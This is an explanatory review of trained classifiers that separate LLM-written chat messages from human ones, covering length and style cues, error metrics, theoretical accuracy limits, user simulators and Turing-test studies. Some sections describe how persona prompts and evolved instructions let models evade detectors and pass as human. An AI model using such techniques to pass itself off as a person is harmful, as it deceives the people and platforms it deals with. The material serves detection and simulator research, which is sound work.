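# Telling LLM-written chat messages from human ones with trained classifiers: length, style and other cues

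## The task, the classifiers and how their success is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write messages that many readers mistake for a person's. To detect LLM-written messages, researchers often train a classifier, a program fitted to texts of known origin that labels each new text "human" or "model". Some classifiers use only surface features, which a program can count without understanding the text, such as words per message or the share of capital letters. Others use the raw text.

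The idea goes back to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human. When a machine takes the interrogator's place, researchers call it a reverse or inverse Turing test. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that Turing's interrogator could follow a suspicious answer with another question, while a classifier gets a fixed text and can't ask for more if the text holds too little evidence.

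A classifier can take a single message (which dialogue researchers call a turn), all the messages from one participant, or the whole conversation. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) classified single replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) measured only the user's messages in conversations with a chatbot.

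Giving a classifier more of the conversation does not always improve its accuracy. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave the commercial detector GPTZero pairs of transcripts from Turing tests, one with a human respondent and one with an AI respondent. GPTZero identified the human in 89% of pairs from the respondents' messages alone, and in 86% from the full transcripts, which added the interrogator's messages. The interrogator was human in both transcripts of every pair. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, warn that when models play both sides of a conversation, a poor simulated assistant can make the whole conversation look artificial, however good the simulated customer is.

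Builders of user simulators perhaps have the most direct use for the answer. A user simulator is an LLM that plays the human user, so that developers can test or train a chatbot without recruiting people. If the simulated user is easier to deal with than a real one, the chatbot will seem to perform better than it does. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users did tend to be easier. They wrote more, made fewer grammatical errors and gave more positive feedback than the real users whose tasks they copied. Social scientists have a similar worry, since some now use LLMs as stand-ins for human participants. Pagan and colleagues note that most researchers check such stand-ins by asking people whether the text sounds human, which they consider a low standard.

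Online platforms have a different reason to detect machine-written text, which is to limit spam and advertising. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes Reddit using its own models against machine-written advertising. According to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026), Reddit's automated systems block 23 million views of spam a day and look for bots from the moment someone creates an account. A platform can therefore use how an account behaves as well as how it writes, while a researcher with a file of transcripts has only the writing.

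### Making a labelled set

To build training data, researchers collect texts known to be written by humans and have a model write counterparts for the same situations. Godghase, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Chatbot from Human*, took more than 750,000 paragraphs from the how-to site WikiHow and had GPT-3.5, now an old model, write a paragraph on the same topic and of about the same length for each. Pagan and colleagues gave models a real social media post and asked for a one-sentence reply in a particular user's style. Researchers label each text as human or LLM-written and usually keep equal numbers of both, so that random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

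Next, researchers decide which differences the classifier may use. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) matched each human answer with a model answer within 20% of its word count. Models tend to write longer answers, so without the matching a classifier could have scored well on length alone. Whether to exclude length depends on the purpose of the test. Someone testing whether a model's wording differs from a human's should control for length. In a user simulator, though, a simulated customer who writes five times as much as a real one is a fault that the classifier should catch.

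Researchers next split the texts into a training part and a test part. Baidya and colleagues trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the other 20%, which for their set of human and ChatGPT answers meant 36,968 and 9,242 texts. The test texts have to stay out of training because a flexible classifier can memorise its examples. Other overlap between the two parts matters too. If both contain messages from the same person, the classifier may do well by recognising that person. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* guards against such overlap by dividing its customer-service data by task, its general chat data by user and its programming data by code repository. Researchers then fit the classifier to the training part and score it on the test part. Because the result depends a little on the random draw, Pagan and colleagues ran the procedure three times with different random seeds and reported the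 average.

All of this assumes that every text has one author. Schnell lists exceptions, such as a person who has a model correct their grammar or one who rewrites a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. Whoever builds a labelled set must assign such texts to a class or leave them out, and that choice determines what the classifier learns to label "model".

### Three kinds of detector

A feature-based classifier receives only a list of numbers, called features. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses 19 features, including words per message, the share of messages under about three words, how much message length varies, and the rates of polite phrases, formal words, hesitations and complaints. Its classifier is a random forest of 200 decision trees. Each tree applies up to twelve yes-or-no tests to the features in sequence, and the forest averages the trees' outputs. Logistic regression is simpler.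 It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers can inspect either kind of model to see which features most affect its predictions.

A fine-tuned encoder works from the raw text, without hand-chosen features. BERT, the best-known encoder, first learns general patterns of language by filling in masked words in a large body of text. Researchers then attach a small output layer with two labels and train the whole network further on their labelled set. Baidya and colleagues did this in a single pass over the training data. An encoder can pick up word order and context that no feature list contains, but it is hard to interpret. Pagan and colleagues used BERT to measure how detectable the replies were and a feature-based random forest to find out why.

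An LLM judge is not trained on labelled examples. Hager and colleagues showed models two transcripts and asked which one was between two humans. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also gives the judge the real user's earlier behaviour. The judge rates on a scale from 1 to 7 which of two replies that user wrote, and a judge of the same kind supplies the training signal for the simulator. Such a judge relies on what it learned about human and machine writing during its own training, which may not suit the messages in question.

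Other detectors need no labels. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that machine text is more predictable. Trained classifiers can also use this measurement as a feature. Baidya and colleagues included the variation in predictability from sentence to sentence in their longest feature list.

### A worked example

Suppose two customers want their money back. One writes "want my money back, wrong size. order 4471". The other writes "Hello, I am writing regarding order 4471. The item I received is the wrong size, and I would like to request a refund. I would appreciate your help. Thank you." A logistic regression with four features and invented weights would treat them like this:

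| Feature | Weight | Terse message | Assistant-style message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.08 | 8, adds 0.64 | 30, adds 2.40 |
| Polite phrases ("appreciate", "thank you") | 0.9 | 0, adds 0 | 2, adds 1.80 |
| Formal words ("regarding") | 1.1 | 0, adds 0 | 1, adds 1.10 |
| Ends with a full stop (1 or 0) | 0.7 | 0, adds 0 | 1, adds 0.70 |
| Constant | | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Sum z | | −2.36 | 3.00 |
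| Probability of "model" | | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The last row comes from the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any sum to a value between 0 and 1. In a real classifier, training finds the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. A weight of 0.9 means that each polite phrase multiplies the odds of "model" by about 2.5. At least the direction of the length weight matches real data. In the customer-service tests of *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, people averaged 9.2 words per message and the default simulator averaged 54.6.

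The classifier has no information about refunds or about who wrote the message, so the longer message would get the same 95% if a courteous person had written it. If a model wrote it and someone cut the last two sentences, changed "regarding" to "about" and removed the final full stop, the sum would fall to −1.16 and the probability to 24%.

### Counting the errors

The user of a classifier sets a threshold, usually 0.5, to turn its probabilities into labels. Accuracy is the share of all texts that get the right label. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the classifier wrongly labels "model", and the false negative rate is the share of model texts that it wrongly labels "human". With equal class sizes, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two rates, so 90% accuracy could mean 2% false positives and 18% false negatives, or the reverse, which would expose many more human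 writers to false accusations.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen model text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A classifier can rank texts well and still label many of them wrongly. Baidya and colleagues trained an encoder called DeBERTa-v3 on ChatGPT answers and tested it on answers from another model, Mistral-7B, with human answers from a different source. AUROC was 0.876, but accuracy was only 57.3%, because nearly all texts scored above the 0.5 threshold. The average score was 0.9997 for model texts and 0.853 for human ones. If the encoder caught practically every model text, as the first average suggests, then it also flagged about 85% of the human ones. A better threshold would have prevented many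 of these errors, but finding one requires labelled examples from the new setting.

The definition of AUROC also explains why detectors score higher when they are given two texts at once. If exactly one of the two is human, the detector only has to rank them, so a badly placed threshold does no harm. GPTZero labelled 77% of Hager and colleagues' dialogues correctly when given them one at a time, and reached 89% on pairs. It would be a mistake to quote the higher figure for a moderator who sees one message at a time.

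In paired tests, a judge can do worse than chance, and a measure of distance from chance hides this. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, asks an LLM judge to pick the real user and reports how far the percentage of correct picks is from 50. One simple simulator scored 42.2 for single messages. The judge was presumably right 92.2% of the time, but a judge that was right only 7.8% of the time would produce the same score, because the measure drops the sign. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, human interrogators did do worse than chance, picking the real person in only about 40% of pairs when the AI was instructed to play a laid-back student. Perhaps they could tell the two apart to some extent but had the labels backwards.

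### The classifier two-sample test

A classifier's accuracy can also be used to test whether two samples come from the same probability distribution, without judging any particular message. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label every item in one sample 0 and every item in the other 1, then shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a test set. They train a classifier, which can be of any kind, on the training set and measure its accuracy on the test set. If the two distributions are identical, the classifier has no difference to learn, and its accuracy should stay near 50%.

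How close accuracy must be to 50% to be consistent with guessing depends on the number of test items, n. Under pure guessing, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n). *DIAL* (2025) uses 400 test conversations to check its dialogue simulators, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so guessing would exceed 54% about one time in twenty. With the 9,242 test texts of Baidya and colleagues, even 51% would be suspicious. A large enough test will therefore detect differences too small to matter, which is a good reason to report the accuracy along with the verdict. The calculation assumes that the test items are independent, which several messages from one conversation are not.

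A result near 50% means only that this classifier, with this much training data, found no difference. Veyret and colleagues tested their most human-like simulator of single customer messages with two classifiers. A logistic regression on word and phrase counts reached 60.6%, and a fine-tuned encoder that was also given the preceding conversation reached 63.6%. A better classifier might have scored higher than both.

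### The best accuracy anyone could reach

The total variation distance between the human and model sources limits how well any classifier can tell them apart. For each possible message x, let H(x) be the probability that the human source produces it and M(x) the probability that the model does. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of |H(x) − M(x)| over all messages. It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no message could come from both.

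Now imagine a detector that knows both probabilities exactly. It can do no better than to name, for each message, the source more likely to produce it, a rule that *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves optimal. With equal class sizes, each message then adds half of the larger probability to the accuracy. The larger of two numbers a and b equals (a + b + |a − b|) / 2. Summing over all messages, H and M each add up to 1 and the absolute differences add up to 2 TV, so the larger probabilities total 1 + TV. Half of that is the accuracy:

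best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

Suppose messages come in only three types, terse, neutral and formal, and that people produce them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while a model produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so TV is half their sum, 0.4, and the ceiling is 70%. The best rule, which no amount of training data can improve on, labels terse messages "human" and everything else "model". It gets 60% of the human messages and 80% of the model's right, which averages to 70%.

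Nobody knows H and M for real messages, so the formula is most useful for working out a minimum distance from a classifier's accuracy. Apart from luck in the test sample, a trained classifier cannot beat the ceiling, so TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. The 63.6% accuracy reported by Veyret and colleagues implies a distance of at least 0.27, though the true distance may be much larger.

The total variation distance (TV) also limits the trade-off between missed model texts and false positives. As *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, the share of model texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV really were 0.28, a platform that tolerated a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 29% of model messages.

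### Two collections, or one message

So 64% accuracy can be a strong result or a useless one, depending on the purpose. With enough test messages, it shows the builder of a simulator that the simulated customers as a group write differently from the real ones. But a moderator who relied on such a classifier to judge individual messages would be wrong 36 times in 100.

The gap comes from the amount of evidence. If a classifier is right 64% of the time on human and model messages alike, a majority vote over its answers on 101 independent messages from the same source would name that source correctly more than 99% of the time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows more generally that as long as TV is above zero, the distance between sets of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This doesn't help a moderator who has only one message, and it helps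 less with a single chat, where each message depends on the ones before.

Two collections can also differ in ways that no single member shows. Liu and colleagues criticise the habit of judging simulated dialogues one at a time for this reason, and compare how often each kind of intent, feedback or emotion occurs across the whole set, using total variation distance on the label frequencies. One user who expresses joy is unremarkable, but a thousand users who keep doing so are not a sample of the public. (Distances between label frequencies can only understate the distance between the texts themselves, because the labels throw information away.)

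Judging a single message also requires knowing how common model-written messages are where the classifier will be used, which a test on a balanced set cannot show. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If a model wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only 16% of its flags are right. If a model wrote half the essays, 95% of the flags are right.

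## The view that simple cues such as length and formality are enough

A language model that plays a customer usually writes longer and tidier messages than a real customer does. On the simplest view of detection, a classifier therefore needs little more than counts of words, polite phrases and formal expressions, and does not need the meaning of the messages. The best support comes from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (May 2026), where a random forest using 19 counted features told real customers from simulated ones almost without error.

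### Real and simulated customers

The customers come from τ²-bench, a benchmark for LLM agents that handle requests for an online shop or an airline. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an item, and some private facts, such as a name and an order number. An LLM normally plays the customer. The human examples come from a separate experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people online to play the customer in 165 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, with three people for each task.

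The people and the simulators therefore had the same kinds of goals, but the people's agent was GPT-5.2 and the simulators' was Gemma 4. Paid participants may also type less than someone with a real refund at stake. Still, neither difference seems likely to explain why the simulators wrote six times as much per message as the people.

Eight of the 19 features describe style, such as message length and politeness. Three describe how the customer gives information, such as how many order numbers or email addresses each message contains. Five count doubts, objections and questions, and the last three count complaints, accusations and changes of approach. A program computes most of the features by searching each conversation for listed words and patterns.

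The researchers trained a separate forest for each combination of simulator model and domain, with these results on the held-out tasks:

| Simulator model | Retail AUROC | Retail accuracy | Airline AUROC | Airline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.000 | 98.8% | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.975 | 96.2% | 0.940 | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.982 | 98.1% | 0.990 | 97.5% |

The accuracies look a little better than they are. The human data has three conversations per task and the default simulator produced only one, so a classifier that always answered "human" would be right about 75% of the time. AUROC does not depend on this imbalance. The tests were also small, and the 98.8% accuracy in retail apparently reflects two mistakes in 160 conversations.

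### Which features matter most

A test in one of the forest's trees is useful if it splits conversations into groups that are mostly human or mostly simulated. A feature's importance is its share of all the sorting the tests do, so the scores of the 19 features add up to 1. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in the retail tasks, the share of very short messages scored 0.257, words per message 0.240 and variation in message length 0.165. Together, these three measures of length make up two thirds of the total. Politeness scored 0.089, bare acknowledgements such as "ok" or "got it" 0.084, and formality only 0.041.

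The study also reports averages for some of the features and how much the human and simulated distributions overlap. The overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, so it limits how well a classifier could do with that feature alone. The last column shows this limit, calculated for equal numbers of human and simulated conversations.

| Feature | People | Default simulator | Overlap | Best accuracy from this feature alone |
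|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality rate | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 97.5% |
| Words per message | 9.2 | 54.6 | 0.16 | 92% |
| Words in the opening message | 20 | 72 | 0.21 | 89.5% |
| Politeness rate | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Uncertainty rate | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 73.5% |
| Emotional expression rate | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.72 | 64% |

These ceilings are probably a bit too high, because small samples tend to make two distributions look further apart than they are. Even so, one number per conversation could apparently provide most of the classifier's accuracy. Formality has the widest gap in the table but little importance in the forest, probably because the conversations with formal wording also had long messages, so formality added little once the forest had split them by length.

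In an exchange from Zhou and colleagues, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the same customer and wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", followed by a sentence about not remembering the order number. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite words such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

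Like GPT-4o, other simulators differ from people in communication style. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulators and scored how closely each one matched people on a scale from 0 to 100. The score for any one measure is 200 times the smaller value divided by the sum of the two values, so 1.0% against 29.0% scores about 7. On communication style, different groups of people scored 87 against one another. The best of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, Qwen3-235B, scored 61, and GPT-4o scored 32. GPT-4o scored 84 on how it gave out information, so it differed from people much more in style.

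Punctuation can be a strong cue too. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages, and people used one in 1.7% of theirs. On equal numbers of model and human messages, a rule that labelled those with a dash "model" and the rest "human" would be right about 79% of the time. That is high for a rule that checks one character in a single message, though a developer could easily remove the dashes.

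Formality is harder to measure. Zhou and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise formal writing, and it rated 70% of the default simulator's messages and 52% of people's as formal. The difference is in the expected direction but far smaller than the one between 0.75 and 0.02 above. Anyone who calls formality a reliable cue should therefore say how they measured it.

### How much a more complex classifier adds

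If simple counts are enough, a classifier that works from the full text should do only slightly better. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compared the two by replacing the 19 features with sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text. With Qwen3-Next-80B as the retail customer, a logistic regression on the embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the forest that used the 19 features.

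*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a shopping experiment at Google, found a larger difference. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which people looked for clothes or shoes with a chatbot's help, and added 3,549 from simulated shoppers. Some simulators worked from written instructions, some also received similar human conversations as examples, and some were models the researchers had fine-tuned on the human conversations. A classifier that counted only words and pairs of neighbouring words reached 92% accuracy, and a Gemini model fine-tuned on the same labelled conversations reached 99%.

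A classifier that counts words and word pairs has thousands of features instead of 19, so it is simple only in a weaker sense. But the test was harder, because the simulators' instructions already stated that real users are usually not verbose and often give short responses, and some of the simulated data came from models trained to write like the human shoppers.

Meshi and colleagues also gave Gemini the task without training it on labelled examples, and its accuracy was 57%. Their prompt included a long list of familiar cues, with typos, slang and fragments as signs of a person and flawless, formal sentences as signs of a simulator. These were roughly the right cues, but the prompt did not include how common each one is among these shoppers. One human participant opened with "I am looking for some stylish and comfortable sneakers for walking everyday", which is complete, polite and correct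 enough to pass for a model's message. A trained classifier can learn from the labels that shoppers in this experiment often write like that.

### General chat

Outside customer service, Liu and colleagues compared about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, on 16 subjects from job applications to songwriting, with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, while six simulators that worked from instructions wrote between 309 and 2,102. Dividing by the number of messages gives about 21 words per message for real users and about 60 to 300 for the simulators.

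Length is again a strong cue, but the typical length of human messages varies by setting. People who played customers averaged 9 words per message, so a 20-word cut-off might work for a shop's help desk, but it would mislabel many ordinary chatbot users as LLMs.

Other cues varied by model. A grammar checker found an error rate of 9.2 for real users and between 2.0 and 3.0 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3, so errors would have been good evidence of a human writer. But GPT-5.2 had a rate of 9.9 when its instructions described it only as a human user, and 6.5 when they gave it a persona suited to the task. Vocabulary was a more consistent cue. Real users scored 59 on a standard measure of lexical diversity, while all six simulators scored between 112 and 153.

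Five of the six simulators wrote messages that scored as easier to read than real users' messages, contrary to the idea that models write in a more elevated way. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text from the length of its words and sentences, put real users' messages at grade 11.4 and those of the five simulators between 6.4 and 9.3. Real users may have scored higher because people leave out full stops, so the formula counts several clauses as one long sentence. A classifier that assumed harder text came from a machine would have used this cue in the wrong direction.

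UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, differed from people in the other direction. It wrote 90 words per conversation, had a lexical diversity of only 21 and made slightly more errors than real users did. It wrote so little partly because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and regenerated any message longer than 25 words. Still, a simulator can also be detected because it writes too little. A random forest can label both very long and very short messages "model", but a logistic regression with a single weight for length cannot.

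### Where the cues come from

To make a chat assistant, developers first train a base model to continue text of every kind, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Good answers are usually complete, polite and well organised. The model seems to keep writing this way when it plays a hurried customer, even though a good imitation would have none of these qualities.

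The clearest evidence that the second step matters comes from comparing the same models before and after it. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) gave six models the first 500 words or so of each of thousands of human texts, including news stories, fiction, blogs and academic articles, and had them write the next 500. The researchers then counted 66 grammatical and stylistic features in the human and machine continuations.

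The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 models used most of these features about as often as people did. The instruction-tuned versions differed more from people, although they were prompted to keep the style, tone and diction of the original text. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns built from verbs and adjectives, such as "development", one and a half to two times as often. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

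Random forests usually separated one model's messages from human ones with 93% to 98% accuracy. Logistic regression did about as well on the instruction-tuned models but reached only about 75% on the base models. Adding up simple counts was therefore not enough for base models, where the forests' advantage suggests that combinations of cues mattered. Assistant training seems to explain much of the success of simple cues.

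This is limited evidence about chat, because the texts were long, the models date from 2024, and the instruction-tuned models received a request while the base models continued the text. The classifiers were also much less accurate on abstracts of scientific papers, where those trained on base-model text did no better than guessing.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's habits in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They gave Qwen 3.5 9B, a small instruction-tuned model, 720 real conversations and had it write two reflections on each, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. They recorded the activations at the start of each reflection, subtracted the assistant values from the user values, and averaged the differences over the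 conversations. They call the resulting direction the user role vector. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, differences of topic should largely cancel out.

The researchers then had the model write requests for 100 everyday goals and shifted its activations along this direction as it wrote. An LLM judge rated the requests from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

| Shift | Brevity | Informality | Pacing of information | Mean |
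|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

A high score for pacing means the writer does not put every detail into the first message. When the goal was to assemble flat-pack furniture, the shift towards the user produced "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" and a short request for guidance. The shift towards the assistant produced a paragraph about laying out the parts, checking them against the diagram and tightening the fasteners at the end.

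One direction changed all three qualities together, as one would expect if they share a cause. It also pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits measured, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, though none of these relations was strong. In a separate test on simulated maths students, conversations with higher activation along the user direction were closer in writing style to those of real students, with a correlation of 0.52. Controlling for length reduced the correlation to 0.38, so length explained part of the resemblance but far from all of it.

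I think a single vector may be too simple to account for a role, as others have suggested, and Jeong and colleagues report evidence against pushing it too far. With the strongest shift, simulated maths students expressed doubt in 57% of their messages, compared with 34% for real students. Most of the work also concerns one small model, and an LLM did the judging.

### Changing the instructions

If the cues come from an assistant's default habits, different instructions might remove them. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested this with "persona policies", added instructions that change how the customer communicates but not the customer's goal or private facts. A program generated ten personas for each task, and an LLM revised the program for up to 70 rounds. Each version received two scores. Human-likeness is the average probability of "human" that the random forest gave to the resulting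 conversations. Coverage rewards a set of personas for spreading over the range of behaviour found among real customers.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the retail customer, this search raised human-likeness from 0.11 to 0.66. Real customers scored 0.96. Results for other models and settings varied:

| Setting and model | People | Default simulator | Personas from one prompt | Evolved personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
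| Retail, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.956 | 0.112 | 0.283 | 0.657 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.916 | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.623 |
| Retail, Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.953 | 0.107 | 0.291 | 0.784 |
| Programming, GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.929 | 0.307 | 0.542 | 0.825 |
| General chat, Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.989 | 0.073 | 0.322 | 0.990 |

Some of the evolved instructions told the simulator to leave order numbers out of the opening message, answer one question at a time, or type in lowercase and shorthand. The personas included a distracted commuter and a forgetful elderly person. Average message length fell from 54.6 words to 11.4, close to the human average of 9.2, and the formality rate fell from 0.75 to 0.05. The opening messages became too short, at 13 words compared with 20 for people.

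The search began with personas that could be terse, sceptical, frustrated or ambiguous, so the researchers might have supplied the traits it was meant to find. To check, they ran it again from personas that were only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient. Human-likeness was 0.84, slightly above the 0.80 for the original starting point when scored the same way.

People also found the evolved simulators convincing. Sixteen raters read retail conversations and judged whether the customer was a person. They answered "human" for 80.4% of the evolved simulators' conversations, 80.0% of the real customers' and 46.5% of the default simulator's. So the search did more than exploit a weakness in the forest. The forest still scored evolved retail customers well below real ones, even though the raters judged both to be human about equally often.

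The same model, with unchanged weights, produced both the 55-word and the 11-word messages, so the long, formal ones reflect its default behaviour, not the limit of its ability. The remaining gap between 0.66 and 0.96 does not mark that limit either, since a longer search or a better model might close it. A high score also does not prove that a simulator is indistinguishable from people, because the forest's training examples included messages from the default simulator but none from the evolved personas. In general chat, the evolved personas matched the human score of 0.99, yet they scored only 50 on Zhou and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale for matching average behaviour, against 81 for people.

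Asking a model to behave more like a human works much less well. Personas from a single prompt raised DeepSeek's retail score only to 0.28. Zhou and colleagues hand-wrote a prompt asking GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, reveal information gradually and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on the same tasks. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, above the 6% for people, and messages with a dash rose from 59% to 73%. The overall match with people got worse, falling from 70.9 to 64.6.

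Fine-tuning can change a model's default style. When Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier only on shoppers simulated from written instructions, it was right every time on new conversations of that kind, but it recognised only 4% of the conversations from a fine-tuned simulator. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator recognised 96% of the instructed simulator's conversations. Simple cues can therefore be enough for a developer who wants to check an off-the-shelf simulator against real users and has examples of both. A moderator who doesn't know which model wrote a message, or what instructions it was given, cannot count on the same cues being there.

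## The view that detection is too unreliable to depend on

A moderator usually doesn't know which model might have written a message or what instructions it had. Sceptics think this makes detection so hard that nobody should act on a classifier's answer. They can cite a detector that its developer withdrew, experiments in which people mistook models for humans, and a proof that every possible detector has limits.

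### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

OpenAI released a free detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes it as a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topics, with the machine texts taken from several developers' models. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

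With equal numbers of human and machine texts, those rates give an accuracy of 58.5%. If a model had written only one text in ten, 24% of the flagged texts would have been machine-written.

Chat messages would have been even harder for the classifier, which OpenAI warned was very unreliable on texts of under 1,000 characters (fewer than 200 words). Few chat messages come close to that length. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody can tell whether a person or a model wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is always the same. The same is true of a chat message that says only "yes" or gives an order number.

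But OpenAI's classifier was a general-purpose one, meant to work on any English text from any model. The random forest in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* only had to separate one known simulator from people doing the same tasks, and it rarely made a mistake. OpenAI's failure is therefore poor evidence against a classifier built for one setting. The result is also old, and general detectors have improved since. Sceptics can fairly answer that a moderator's problem looks more like OpenAI's than the simulator developer's, and that GPTZero's 77% on single Turing test dialogues is still too low to justify accusing anyone.

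### Turing tests with a human interrogator

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, have run Turing tests on several models. In their earlier tests, each interrogator chatted with one respondent and then said whether it was human. When a prompt gave the model a persona, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time.

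Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used a version of the Turing test that should be harder for the machine. The interrogator chatted with a person and a model at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to choose which was the person. In total, 126 students and 158 workers recruited online took turns as interrogator and respondent. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game. The table shows how often interrogators chose the model as the person.

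| Machine respondent | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention, and mostly they were. Yet they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human far more often than they chose the real person they were comparing it with.

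Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games, which had nearly three times as many messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, and interrogators picked it as the human in 59% of games. Llama's rate was 56%, compared with 65% among online workers in the shorter games, a difference that could be due to chance.

The persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, made most of the difference. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the full prompt, which asks for replies of mostly under five words with no full stop at the end. The prompt therefore removes several of the cues that gave simulated customers away. In a UC San Diego news release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy to prompt these models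 to be indistinguishable from humans".

If interrogators take a casual style as the sign of a human, a model that uses slang can beat a careful human writer on style alone, since nobody told the human participants to use slang or leave out full stops. This weakens Jones and Bergen's argument that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation because the model has to seem more human than the actual person it is up against. Jones and Bergen also suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they had played the same character.

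### Readers and models as judges

Most people who come across a bot online only read what it wrote to someone else. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from one of Jones and Bergen's earlier tests, half of them with a human respondent. They asked 109 students to judge 50 transcripts each, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge all 500.

The original interrogators had been right about 64.8% of these respondents. The students were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. The students called real people human in 58% of cases and the best GPT-4 respondent human in 78%. The gap was wider when GPT-4 was the judge: it called real people human in 35% of cases and that GPT-4 respondent human in 71%.

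Reading conversations instead of asking questions may have had little to do with the students' poor result. The students came from one university, while the interrogators had responded to social media posts. In 2025, Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison in *Judging the Judges* with students from the same population in both roles, and most of the gap disappeared. Interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, not a significant difference. GPT-4o was right 49% of the time as the judge.

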